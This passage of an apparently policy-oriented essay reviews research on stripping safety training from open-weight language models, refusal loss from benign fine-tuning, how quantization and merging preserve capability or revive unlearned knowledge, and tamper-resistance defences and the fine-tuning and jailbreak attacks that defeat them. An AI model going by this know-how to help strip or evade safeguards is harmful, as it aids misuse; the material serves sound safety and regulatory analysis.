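Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what removal leaves behind. The researchers, who work at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, would ideally have asked models realistic dangerous questions and compared the replies with experts' answers. They knew of no such set of questions, and publishing one could itself help attackers. They therefore ran two separate tests and multiplied the results:

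usable dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × rate of compliance

The researchers measured accuracy with a public test of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, but a model that answers them well probably also has dangerous knowledge. They took whichever of the four options the model rated most probable as its answer, even when its most likely reply was a refusal, so that refusals would not be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. To measure compliance, they wrote 1,111 openly harmful questions with the help of a language model and used software to judge whether each reply complied. The safety gap is accuracy multiplied by compliance after removal, minus the same product before removal.

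To take an example with invented figures, suppose a small and a large model each comply with 4 percent of harmful requests when released and 90 percent after someone removes their refusals, while their accuracy stays the same.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Usable capability as released | Usable capability after removal | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 50% × 4% = 2% | 50% × 90% = 45% | 43 points |
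| Large | 80% | 80% × 4% = 3.2% | 80% × 90% = 72% | 68.8 points |

A regulator who tested only the released versions would find them about equally safe, at 2 and 3.2 percent, but removing their safety training leaves them 27 percentage points apart.

The real results followed the same pattern. Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion weights, and five Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 to 72 billion. On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama to about 85 percent for the largest, and removing the refusals barely changed it. The released Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of harmful requests, while the stripped ones complied with up to 95 percent. Usable capability therefore stayed low in most released models whatever their size, but grew with size in the stripped ones. The gap between released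 and stripped models also widened with size in the Qwen family.

The largest Llama took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train by the European Commission's formula, assuming Meta used the same 15 trillion tokens as for Llama 3 70B. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore have covered it, but not the 70-billion-weight models. It was also the hardest to test, because the researchers had only one server with eight H100 chips and could apply only one of their two removal methods, to a quantized copy.

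### How far to trust the measure

Multiplying a model's compliance rate by the share of questions it knows the answers to can overestimate how many it will answer correctly, because it might comply mainly with the questions it knows least about. The error is small for a model whose safety training has been thoroughly removed, because it refuses few questions. If it complies with 95 percent of questions and knows the answers to 85 percent, it must answer between 80 and 85 percent correctly, and the product is about 81 percent.

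Guessing is a larger flaw, but correcting for it strengthens the finding. A model that knows nothing will get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so 25 percent accuracy should count as zero. With this correction, the smallest Llama's score falls from 55 percent to 40, and the largest one's falls from 85 percent to 80. The largest model then has twice the tested knowledge of the smallest, rather than about one and a half times as much.

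The weakest inference is from a model answering such questions to it helping someone do harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three ways to evaluate misuse: automated tests, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and trials that measure how much a model helps people. Multiple-choice questions are automated tests, and the paper calls the field "methodologically immature", partly because testers often disclose little about their methods. In OpenAI's tests, the modified gpt-oss beat experts on one set of questions but not at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would overstate the danger if models answer dangerous questions worse than the harmless substitutes.

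Removal can also damage a model in ways that multiple-choice questions don't detect. The researchers asked the Llama models harmless trivia questions and had another AI model grade the replies. Grades typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points after one kind of removal, with smaller losses in larger models, but hardly changed after the other. Opponents of inherited status are right that some stripped models are worse than the originals, but the loss is avoidable and is smallest in the large models that a treaty would cover.

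### Refusals lost by accident

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, a finding that Fraser and colleagues trace to an experiment Qi and colleagues first published in 2023. In that experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model gave more harmful responses after training on innocuous, general-purpose instructions.

Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, then asked how reliably researchers can measure the effect. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two harmless question-and-answer datasets. They repeated each training run five times with different random starting values and saved the model at five stages. These runs and a further experiment on the causes produced 150 versions. The researchers gave each version 440 unsafe requests and had another model judge the replies.

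Compliance with unsafe requests rose substantially in all four combinations of model and training set, but the size of the increase varied even between runs that should have been equivalent. In the most extreme case, two versions of the Llama model that differed only in their random values complied with 73 percent and 82 percent of the requests. A regulator that rejected models with compliance rates above 80 percent would have passed the first and failed the second.

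In the further experiment, the researchers trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. Its safety training weakened much less than when they used answers written by people, which suggests that most of the loss comes from the content of the new answers rather than from retraining itself.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), a paper from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, compares some of the fine-tunes that people have actually published with the original models. Laboratory experiments cannot show what happens to these fine-tunes. The paper scores safety and general ability from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. A negative loss in the table means the average fine-tune was safer than its original.

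| Original model | Fine-tunes tested | Average loss of safety | Average loss of general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 4.9 points | 9.5 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | −0.7 points | 9.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | −1.4 points | 13.4 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | 2.3 points | 8.5 points |

Individual fine-tunes varied widely around these averages. One Llama 3.2 fine-tune lost 14 points of safety, while one Qwen3 fine-tune gained 18. The Llama 3.2 average also includes Meta's base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests and is not an ordinary fine-tune. Without it, the average loss falls from 4.9 points to about 3.1.

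Each group has only four or eight models, so one unusual model can shift the average a lot. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models, including some that people had deliberately made unsafe, and they warn that the averages do not describe Hugging Face as a whole. Their three AI judges all agreed on only 22 percent of the items, and Han and Takahashi treat the exact point values as approximate.

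The measured effect of removing safety training also depends on the requests used in the test. The original Llama 3.2 scored only 56 for safety, because the tests included tricks meant to get past refusals. A copy deliberately modified to remove its safety training scored just 1.9 points lower. Either the removal was ineffective, or the original already failed so often on this test that removal made little difference. Dombrowski and colleagues asked their harmful questions plainly, so there were more refusals for removal to eliminate.

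Together, the two studies show that harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, but not that it always does so in practice. A regulator should not assume that every recipe assistant has lost its safety training, but a company that fine-tunes a model should not rely on it to refuse what the original refused.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The danger of a copy stripped of its safety training depends on how capable the best open-weight models are. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, estimated that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the lag was six to ten months in the institute's evaluations between January and September 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the lag in general capability at less than a year.

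UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on this test and the leading US models scored 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

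In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network might be harder to attack.

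The testers did not remove any safeguards from Kimi K3. The model helped with both kinds of attack without refusing, so its users had no refusals to remove in this field. The testers did switch off the outer safeguards of the closed US models to measure their full ability, but those safeguards are on in the public versions. For an ordinary attacker, the practical difference between Kimi K3 and a closed model may therefore be smaller than the scores suggest.

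No one appears to have published an independent evaluation of a leading 2026 open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The stripped copies of GLM-5.3 that reached Hugging Face and a commercial service are evidence that people can alter such models, but not of what the work cost or how much capability remained.

The lag suggests roughly how long the present gap might last. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its closed Claude Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. If the lag of four to seven months held, open-weight models would have reached a comparable level between August and November. But the lag describes past releases and may not hold, because developers can choose to widen it. In October, Moonshot said it had left cyber-related data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*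 (2026). That doesn't establish whether the omission would survive later training.

### Where the premise holds

Premise 2 is well supported for open-weight models whose only safeguard is training to refuse. Someone can remove that safeguard for a few dollars, and the dangerous knowledge stays. The largest model measured has 405 billion weights. For the larger models of 2026, the evidence is that stripped copies are already circulating, and there is no known reason why size should protect these models. Removal will cost more for them, if only because they need many chips to run, but a company or a well-funded group could afford it.

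The premise that safety training is cheap to remove is only partly relevant to closed models, because the developer can still switch off an altered copy. Kimi K3 is a different kind of exception, because even the original does not refuse cyber tasks. A rule triggered by the removal of refusals would therefore miss every copy of it, while a rule based on capability would cover both the original and its copies.

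Premise 1, that the ancestor is dangerous enough to cover, needs its own evidence. Removing a model's safety training does not by itself make the model dangerous. For example, gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's "High" level even without its refusals. In 2024, a US government review of open-weight models found too little evidence to justify restricting them, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, but the review recommended preparing to act as abilities grew. Kimi K3's results are a reason to revisit that judgement for cyberattacks, but they do not settle the question for biological weapons.

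The evidence also supports a firmer presumption of retained ability for models whose safety training was deliberately removed than for ordinary fine-tunes. Deliberate removal left accuracy on hazardous questions almost unchanged. The published fine-tunes that Han and Takahashi tested had less general ability than the originals in all four model families, although the average fine-tune of the largest model still scored 43, against 51 for the original. This loss is a reason to let the makers of ordinary fine-tunes show that a dangerous ability has gone, but it is too small to justify assuming so without a test.

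## What quantization and merging cost and change

A compute threshold can miss quantization and merging because neither has to involve training. Whether the resulting models should also be covered depends largely on how much of the covered model's ability they keep. Merging adds a further problem because a merged model comes from several models.

### How quantization works

A quantization program divides a model's weights into small groups, often of 64 or 128. In a common version, it finds the largest weight in each group, ignoring minus signs, and uses it to set the group's scale, which is the size of one rounding step. It divides each weight by the scale, rounds the answer to a whole number and stores that number instead of the weight. When someone runs the model, the software multiplies the two together again:

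weight ≈ scale × stored integer

With N bits per weight, the scale is the largest absolute value among the weights divided by 2^(N−1). Four bits can represent the sixteen integers from −8 to 7, and eight bits can represent 256. If a group has four weights and the largest in absolute value is −0.80, the scale is 0.80 / 8 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.80 / 128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits.

| Original weight | Integer at 4 bits | Restored weight | Integer at 8 bits | Restored weight |
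|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −8 | −0.80 | −128 | −0.80 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.30 | 53 | 0.331 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 19 | 0.119 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.038 |

Small groups matter because one unusually large weight makes the steps coarser for every weight that shares its scale. If the four weights above shared a scale with a weight of −8, each 4-bit step would be 1, and the last three would round to zero. *Calibration and Transformation-Free Weight-Only LLMs Quantization via Dynamic Grouping* (2025) reports that every method tested failed badly at 4 bits when each table of weights had a single scale. More careful programs also run sample text through the model to find the weights that matter most, and protect those from rounding errors.

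A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds about a gigabyte. Real files are often larger, because their makers keep sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, found that two files labelled "4-bit" used 5.2 and 4.9 bits per weight. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B's peak memory use, which includes more than the weights, fell from 148.2 to 53.6 gigabytes at 4 bits. The model then fits on one H100 chip instead of two.

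Quantizing a model takes almost no compute. If simple rounding takes ten operations per weight, rounding 70 billion weights takes 7 × 10^11 operations, less than a millionth of the compute used in the half-hour run that removed Llama 3 70B's refusals. Muller, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *SINQ*, timed several quantization methods against simple rounding on the same hardware. Their own method took 1.1 times as long as rounding, and a popular method that uses sample text took over 30 times as long.

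### How much ability survives

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran over 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. On one collection of tests, the 8-bit versions kept 99.75 percent of the original score on average and the 4-bit versions kept 99.36 percent. On a harder collection, the 4-bit versions kept 96.1 percent with 8 billion weights, 97.4 percent with 70 billion and 98.9 percent with 405 billion.

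Later measurements mostly agree. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a maximum loss of 3.1 percentage points across five models and several precisions. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a Qwen 3.5 model with nine billion weights completed 81.3 percent of its tasks at 16 bits and 80.0 percent at 4 bits. The 4-bit version needed about 6.5 gigabytes. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that 8-bit versions usually stayed within 2.5 percent of the original's accuracy, while 4-bit results varied more with the method and the task, and smaller models lost the most accuracy.

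The number of bits alone does not predict how much performance a model loses, though. In the Finnish health-records study, Llama 3.1 70B scored 95.3 percent at 16 bits and 92.1 percent at 4 bits, but only 65.1 percent at 8 bits. Another model of the same size fell from 94.8 to 11.2 percent at 8 bits. Kurtić and colleagues also saw a noticeable loss with one 8-bit method at this size, but it almost vanished after they adjusted the method. A treaty that ended coverage below a certain number of bits would therefore do a poor job of separating capable models from degraded ones.

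Accuracy usually starts to break down somewhere below 4 bits, and earlier with crude methods. Muller and colleagues measured perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts text, on a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights. The original scored 7.6. At 3 bits, simple rounding raised this to 30.8, while their best method raised it only to 8.5. In preliminary results on competition mathematics, simple rounding even at 4 bits lowered the score of a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights from 70 to 58 percent, while the better method lowered it only to 68 percent.

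*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) found that, for a fixed amount of memory, 4 bits gives the best compromise between efficiency and reliability, meaning mainly how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. But models may be becoming usable at lower precision. Ferrara tested versions of Qwen3.6-27B down to 1.1 bits per weight, and the smallest still scored 88 percent on a general-knowledge test, against 95 percent for the larger versions.

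All these tests used ordinary tasks. The best sign that dangerous knowledge also survives quantization comes from FAR.AI's experiment on removing refusals. Its copy of the Llama model with 405 billion weights was quantized and had its refusals removed, yet it did about as well as the original on hazardous biology questions.

### Refusals and removed knowledge

Rounding every weight could also disturb a model's refusals. In Ferrara's tests, Qwen3.6-27B refused 98 percent of directly harmful requests at every level of quantization. (Asked open-ended questions, the same versions volunteered stereotypes in about a quarter of their answers, but whether this got worse with fewer bits depended on which AI model did the judging.)

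Smaller models' behavior is less stable under quantization. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested a Qwen3 model with four billion weights on 300 requests that it should have refused. The model complied with 14.7 percent at 16 bits, 13.3 percent at 8 bits, and either 11 or 19 percent at 4 bits, depending on the quantization method. The 19 percent figure is only 13 more requests than at 16 bits, which could easily be chance. But that 4-bit version also complied with more requests to deceive people, 54 percent compared with 43 percent at 16 bits, and that increase is harder to attribute to chance.

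A version with 1.7 billion weights complied with 57 percent of unsafe requests at 16 bits and 78 percent at 4 bits. But 42 percent of its 4-bit answers were repetitive nonsense, and its score on a programming test fell from 41 to 9 percent, so much of what the judge counted as compliance was probably useless. A large quantized model most likely refuses about as often as its original, although the largest model in these tests had 27 billion weights, far fewer than the models a treaty would cover.

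Quantization can restore knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. "Unlearning" is further training meant to make a model forget particular material without harming its other abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested several unlearning methods on models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With methods designed to preserve other abilities, the models retained an average of 21 percent of the material they were supposed to forget. That figure rose to 83 percent after 4-bit quantization but changed little after 8-bit quantization.

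Unlearning that spares a model's other abilities changes each weight only slightly, and coarse rounding can erase the change. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200, so the rounding step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 at 4 bits, and the quantized model behaves as if the unlearning had not happened. At 8 bits they round to 19 and 21 steps, so the change survives. Zhang and colleagues prevented most of the recovery of unlearned material by making larger changes to selected parts of the model, but in one case this reduced the model's score for factual accuracy to zero.

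This exposes a weakness in the illustrative clause for inheritance by default, which also exempts conversions of an exempted descendant. If the descendant's maker had removed its dangerous abilities by unlearning, a 4-bit conversion might bring them back in a model that was no longer covered. The clause's retraining test might reveal the hidden knowledge, but testers should also quantize the model and test it again, which is far cheaper than retraining. The size of the effect for weapons knowledge is uncertain because the evidence comes from news articles and novels, though the arithmetic of quantization is the same.

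### How merging works

The simplest merge is a weighted average. If a is the first parent's share, each weight in the merged model is

merged weight = a × first parent's weight + (1 − a) × second parent's weight

Suppose three corresponding weights are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.1 in one parent and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 in the other. An equal merge gives 0.6, 0 and 0.2. If the first parent has a three-quarters share, the results are 0.7, −0.1 and 0.15.

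Other methods start from a common ancestor and add the changes that different fine-tunes made to it. If a weight is 0.50 in the ancestor, 0.56 in a medical fine-tune and 0.47 in a programming fine-tune, adding both changes gives 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.53. People also build models by stacking whole layers from several parents, without averaging their weights.

Averaging requires models with the same layout of weights and, for good results, the same starting point. In two models trained separately from scratch, weights at the same position may serve different purposes, so their average means little. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that first rearrange one model to match the other, but these were not yet as successful or widely used.

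MergeKit is a free program from the company Arcee for merging models. It loads only the weights it needs at a time, so it can run on a laptop with little memory and no GPU. Averaging two models with 70 billion weights each takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, few enough that most of the time goes to reading two 140-gigabyte files and writing a third. That takes about seven minutes on a drive that handles one gigabyte a second. Arcee also offers a web page where users choose a method and merge models with a few clicks.

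### What a merged model keeps

Goddard and colleagues merged Llama 2 7B Chat with Meditron 7B, a medical model built from the same Llama 2 base. The table gives some of their scores in percent.

| Test | Llama 2 Chat | Meditron | Simple average | A more selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions | 35.9 | 38.4 | 39.1 | 36.4 |
| Other medical exam questions | 35.5 | 24.1 | 36.7 | 27.6 |
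| General knowledge | 46.4 | 33.1 | 48.4 | 41.2 |

The simple average did better than both parents on these three tests and on the three others the researchers ran. The more selective method, which discarded part of each parent's changes, scored between the parents on the first three. The gains from averaging are small, and the researchers were testing their own company's product. Still, a merged model can apparently keep both parents' strengths and may perform slightly better than either.

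*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) found that several popular merging methods passed on the original models' unsafe behaviour along with their expertise. Adding safety examples to the data that guides some merging methods produced models that did well on both safety and expertise. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes the failures after plain merging as a "small but important" set, which suggests that some merged models look safe on most requests.

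Merging can also restore safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a fine-tuned model with the original model recovered some of the safety lost in fine-tuning. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the arithmetic used to add safety behaviour to a model can also remove it.

Dangerous knowledge seems more stable than safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging each of two instruction-trained models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with its own base model in shares from 10 to 90 percent. As the base model's share rose, safety scores on a test of toxic language fell to roughly the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved, staying between 60 and 62 percent for Qwen. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new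 risk, because anyone can already download the base model. That argument is reasonable for a public base model merged with its own fine-tune, but it does not apply to a merge that combines abilities from two different fine-tunes, or to one whose base model was never public.

### The status of a quantized model

Some quantization methods run sample text through the model, but even this would add very little to the total under a rule that counts added training compute. Running a million tokens through a model with 70 billion weights takes only about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, and most people would not call it training. SB 1047 avoided this problem by attaching no compute condition to changes other than fine-tuning.

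Inheritance is easy to justify for quantized models. On the earlier scale of dangerous ability, the ancestor scored 80 and the treaty's threshold was 50. A 4-bit version that kept 96 percent of that ability would score about 77. To fall below the threshold, a version would have to lose more than three eighths of the ancestor's score, which would make it of little use to the people who normally want quantized models. Anyone who makes such a version can apply to have it removed from coverage.

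Quantization also reduces the hardware needed to run a model. The model with 2.8 trillion weights that needed 18 H100 chips at 4 bits would need about 14 at 3 bits for the weights alone, few enough to be kept outside the monitored facilities in MIRI's draft. So the modification that looks most like a harmless technical conversion may let more people run the model.

### Three rules for a merged model

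A treaty could settle the status of a merged model in at least three ways. It could cover any merge with a covered parent, give the merge the status of the parent with the largest share, or ignore the parents and test the result.

The hard case is less common because the parents need a common starting point. If both descend from the same covered model, inheritance already covers both, and the three rules will seldom disagree. If they were trained separately from scratch, a simple average of them will probably be a poor model. The choice of rule matters most when one parent is covered and another from the same family is not. Suppose a treaty covers models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, and a developer publishes an uncovered base model that took 9 × 10^25. One company adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training, which makes its version covered. A hobbyist lightly fine-tunes the same base, producing an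 uncovered version that should merge well with the company's.

Covering every merge with a covered parent is simple to apply and hard to evade, but coverage can spread quickly. If one in ten models in a family is covered and people merge random pairs, 19 percent of the first generation of merges will be covered, 34 percent of the second and 57 percent of the third. Coverage would rarely spread through averaging to families that started from a different model, because their models are usually incompatible. But within the family, it could reach many merges that take very little from the covered parent.

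The largest-share rule exempts those merges but, like a minimum share, lets someone blend in a covered model step by step. If each round adds the covered model at a share of 49 percent, its total share after n rounds is 1 − 0.51^n, which is 74 percent after two rounds and 97 percent after five. With three parents, the rule can also exempt a merge that comes mostly from covered models. If an uncovered model contributes 40 percent and two covered models contribute 30 percent each, the uncovered model has the largest share.

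Adding up the covered shares across parents and generations would fix both problems, but only for merges that average their parents' weights. When someone adds the changes from three fine-tunes to a common ancestor, the parents have no shares that sum to 100 percent. A parent's share of the weights also does not measure its share of the abilities. The experiments above do not establish how much dangerous ability a merge keeps when the dangerous parent contributes only 5 percent of it, so drafters would have little basis for choosing a minimum share.

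Testing the resulting model measures its dangerous abilities directly, and only this approach would cover a merge that is dangerous when neither parent was. Two uncovered parents that each scored 48 could in principle produce a model that scored 52. The difficulty is that testing takes more resources than merging. One person with a laptop can make dozens of merges in a day, while a single careful test for dangerous abilities may need specialists.

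| Merge | Any covered parent | Largest share | Test of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered and uncovered parents, half each | Covered | A tie, so the treaty needs a further rule | Depends on the abilities found |
| 1 percent from a covered parent | Covered | Uncovered | Probably uncovered |
| 49 percent from a covered parent, repeated five times | Covered | Uncovered, if regulators look only at the last merge | Probably covered |
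| Two uncovered parents, with a result above the threshold | Uncovered | Uncovered | Covered |

The first and third rules work better together, as in the illustrative clause. With both in place, only people who wanted a merge removed from coverage would have to wait for testers. How harsh this is for the 1 percent merge depends on the duties that come with coverage. A merge of uncovered parent models would need the same route into coverage as any newly trained model whose abilities turn out to exceed the threshold.

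## Whether safety training can be made to survive modification

Under inheritance by default, regulators presume that a descendant keeps its ancestor's dangerous abilities and may have lost its safeguards. If safeguards survived modification, regulators could presume that a descendant was about as safe as its ancestor, and premise 2 would be false for any model protected in this way. Researchers have tried two main ways to build such safeguards. Some train a finished model to resist later fine-tuning, and others leave dangerous material out of the model's initial training data.

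### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as training that scrambles the way it processes text about weapons. The training program then plays the attacker. It fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on dangerous material for 64 steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights. It measures how much ability the copy has regained, and changes the original's weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, the program minimises

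a × (ability regained after a simulated attack) + b × (damage to ordinary ability)

For dangerous knowledge, the researchers set a to three or four times b. They applied the method to a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, then attacked the resulting model in up to 26 ways, using 500 steps of fine-tuning by default. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly. Guessing would get 25% right.

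| Hazardous subject | Unprotected model | Protected, before attacks | Protected, average after attacks | Other subjects, unprotected and protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

With an older defence, the biology score climbed back to 64.9, so TAR looked like a large advance, though it lowered the model's scores on other subjects by about 10.6 points. TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9 percent of attempts to get harmful answers from the protected model succeeded, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model.

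### How the defences fared with other testers

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the original biology attacks on a published TAR model. They ran each attack five times and changed little except the random order of the training examples. Tamirisa's team had reported that two of the attacks failed and the third partly succeeded. In the new tests, the most successful run of each attack raised the model's score above 60 percent, close to the unprotected model's score.

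An average understates this weakness, because an attacker can keep the best result and discard the rest. If one run in five succeeds, an attacker who tries ten runs has an 89 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^10). The paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but 20 of the 28 biology attacks were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. A later version claims resistance to only hundreds of steps.

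The knowledge also remained in the models. An early TAR model's score on the biology questions rose from about 25 percent to over 45 percent when the testers changed the format of the questions. Fine-tuning a later version on material unrelated to weapons largely restored its score too. A second defence, meant to stop a model from answering harmful questions, lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

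Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, tried to measure protection and usefulness together. Every 100 steps of an attack, they multiplied the share of hazardous questions a model got wrong by its average score on ordinary tests, then added up the results. TAR came last of eleven models because its ordinary ability collapsed. The best of the three defended models scored 0.321, barely more than an undefended Llama model at 0.316. A treaty body should measure protection and usefulness separately, since a model that has become useless may be a commercial failure without being dangerous.

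Attackers do not have to fine-tune a model to get past its defences. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and another defence on models with roughly one to eight billion weights, using two well-known kinds of attack that involve no further training. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from below 10 percent in most cases to between 16 and 96 percent. The higher figures come from a generous measure, which counted a request as successful if any of up to 96 variations worked. TAR held up better than the other defence. On one set of requests, the stronger attack succeeded 26 percent of the time against TAR and 85 percent against the unprotected model. Kuo and colleagues propose an addition to the training that lowers the success rates by 10 to 20 percent, but many attacks still work.

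### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea that a model cannot reveal what it never learned. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. To filter the text, a program searched each document for terms on a list of suspicious words. The strictest version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the main training set. A milder version, used in the last stage of training, passed these documents to a small AI model that decided which to remove. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

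The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text removed from their training data, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid a defence that the researchers had added after training.

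Filtering does not stop a user from supplying the missing information. When the researchers gave a filtered model the relevant scientific abstract, it answered questions about biological threats well. Adding a defence after training prevented the model from using the abstract this way, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text at the same time. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the text can also read it without a model. That is reassuring when one abstract contains the answer, but less so when an attacker needs help combining and applying many papers.

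Another limit of the experiment is that none of its models was competitive for its size, because the researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model answered half the hazard questions correctly. Adding false biology documents to the training data brought no clear benefit and often increased the filtered models' scores on the hazard questions.

It is also uncertain which dangers filtering can address. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) questions whether filtering can separate harmful abilities from closely related useful ones, such as attacking computers from defending them. Moonshot faced this difficulty when it left cyber-related data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, because a model that learns to find and repair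 software flaws has learned much of what an attacker needs.

### The price of putting the knowledge back

Running ten thousand steps is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts it at about $200. Both figures leave out the cost of collecting suitable text, which O'Brien's team expects to be the greater obstacle. The team's attack data came from a project that had spent over $200,000 on datasets and test questions. But once someone publishes such a collection, later attackers can use it for free.

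Maiwald's team, which includes researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, directly measured the cost of restoring lost performance. They trained models to predict missing parts of protein sequences, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. This filtering lowered performance on viral proteins, most of all in the larger models, but hardly affected performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the omitted proteins then restored the lost performance in models of every size. For the largest model, which has three billion weights, this took 1.4 to 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or $47 to $79 of time on H100 chips.

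A newer defence adds active suppression to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical documents from the training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed text. A suppressed model with about a billion weights needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, while a model that had only been filtered needed 0.10 million. That is about twenty times as much text, but by the European Commission's formula it takes only 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, or about 13 seconds on one H100 at top speed. The suppressed model's weakness at answering medical questions lasted longer, and it still trailed the filtered model after an attack about eight times as long.

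All these models are tiny compared with those a treaty would cover, so it matters how the cost of recovery grows with size. Suppose the hypothetical ancestor has a trillion weights and its developer filtered its training data. If restoring the knowledge took 305 million tokens whatever the model's size, it would require 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP and cost about $1,000 at the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier. If it took the same share of the original training as in O'Brien's experiment, about 0.055 percent, it would require 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP and cost about $31,000.

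The evidence is mixed. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed roughly 0.1 million tokens at every size, which fits the lower estimate, but the protein models needed a larger share of the original training as they grew, which fits the higher one. Suppression also became harder to undo in larger models, and its advantage over filtering alone grew from three times to twenty.

### A missing ability and a trained refusal

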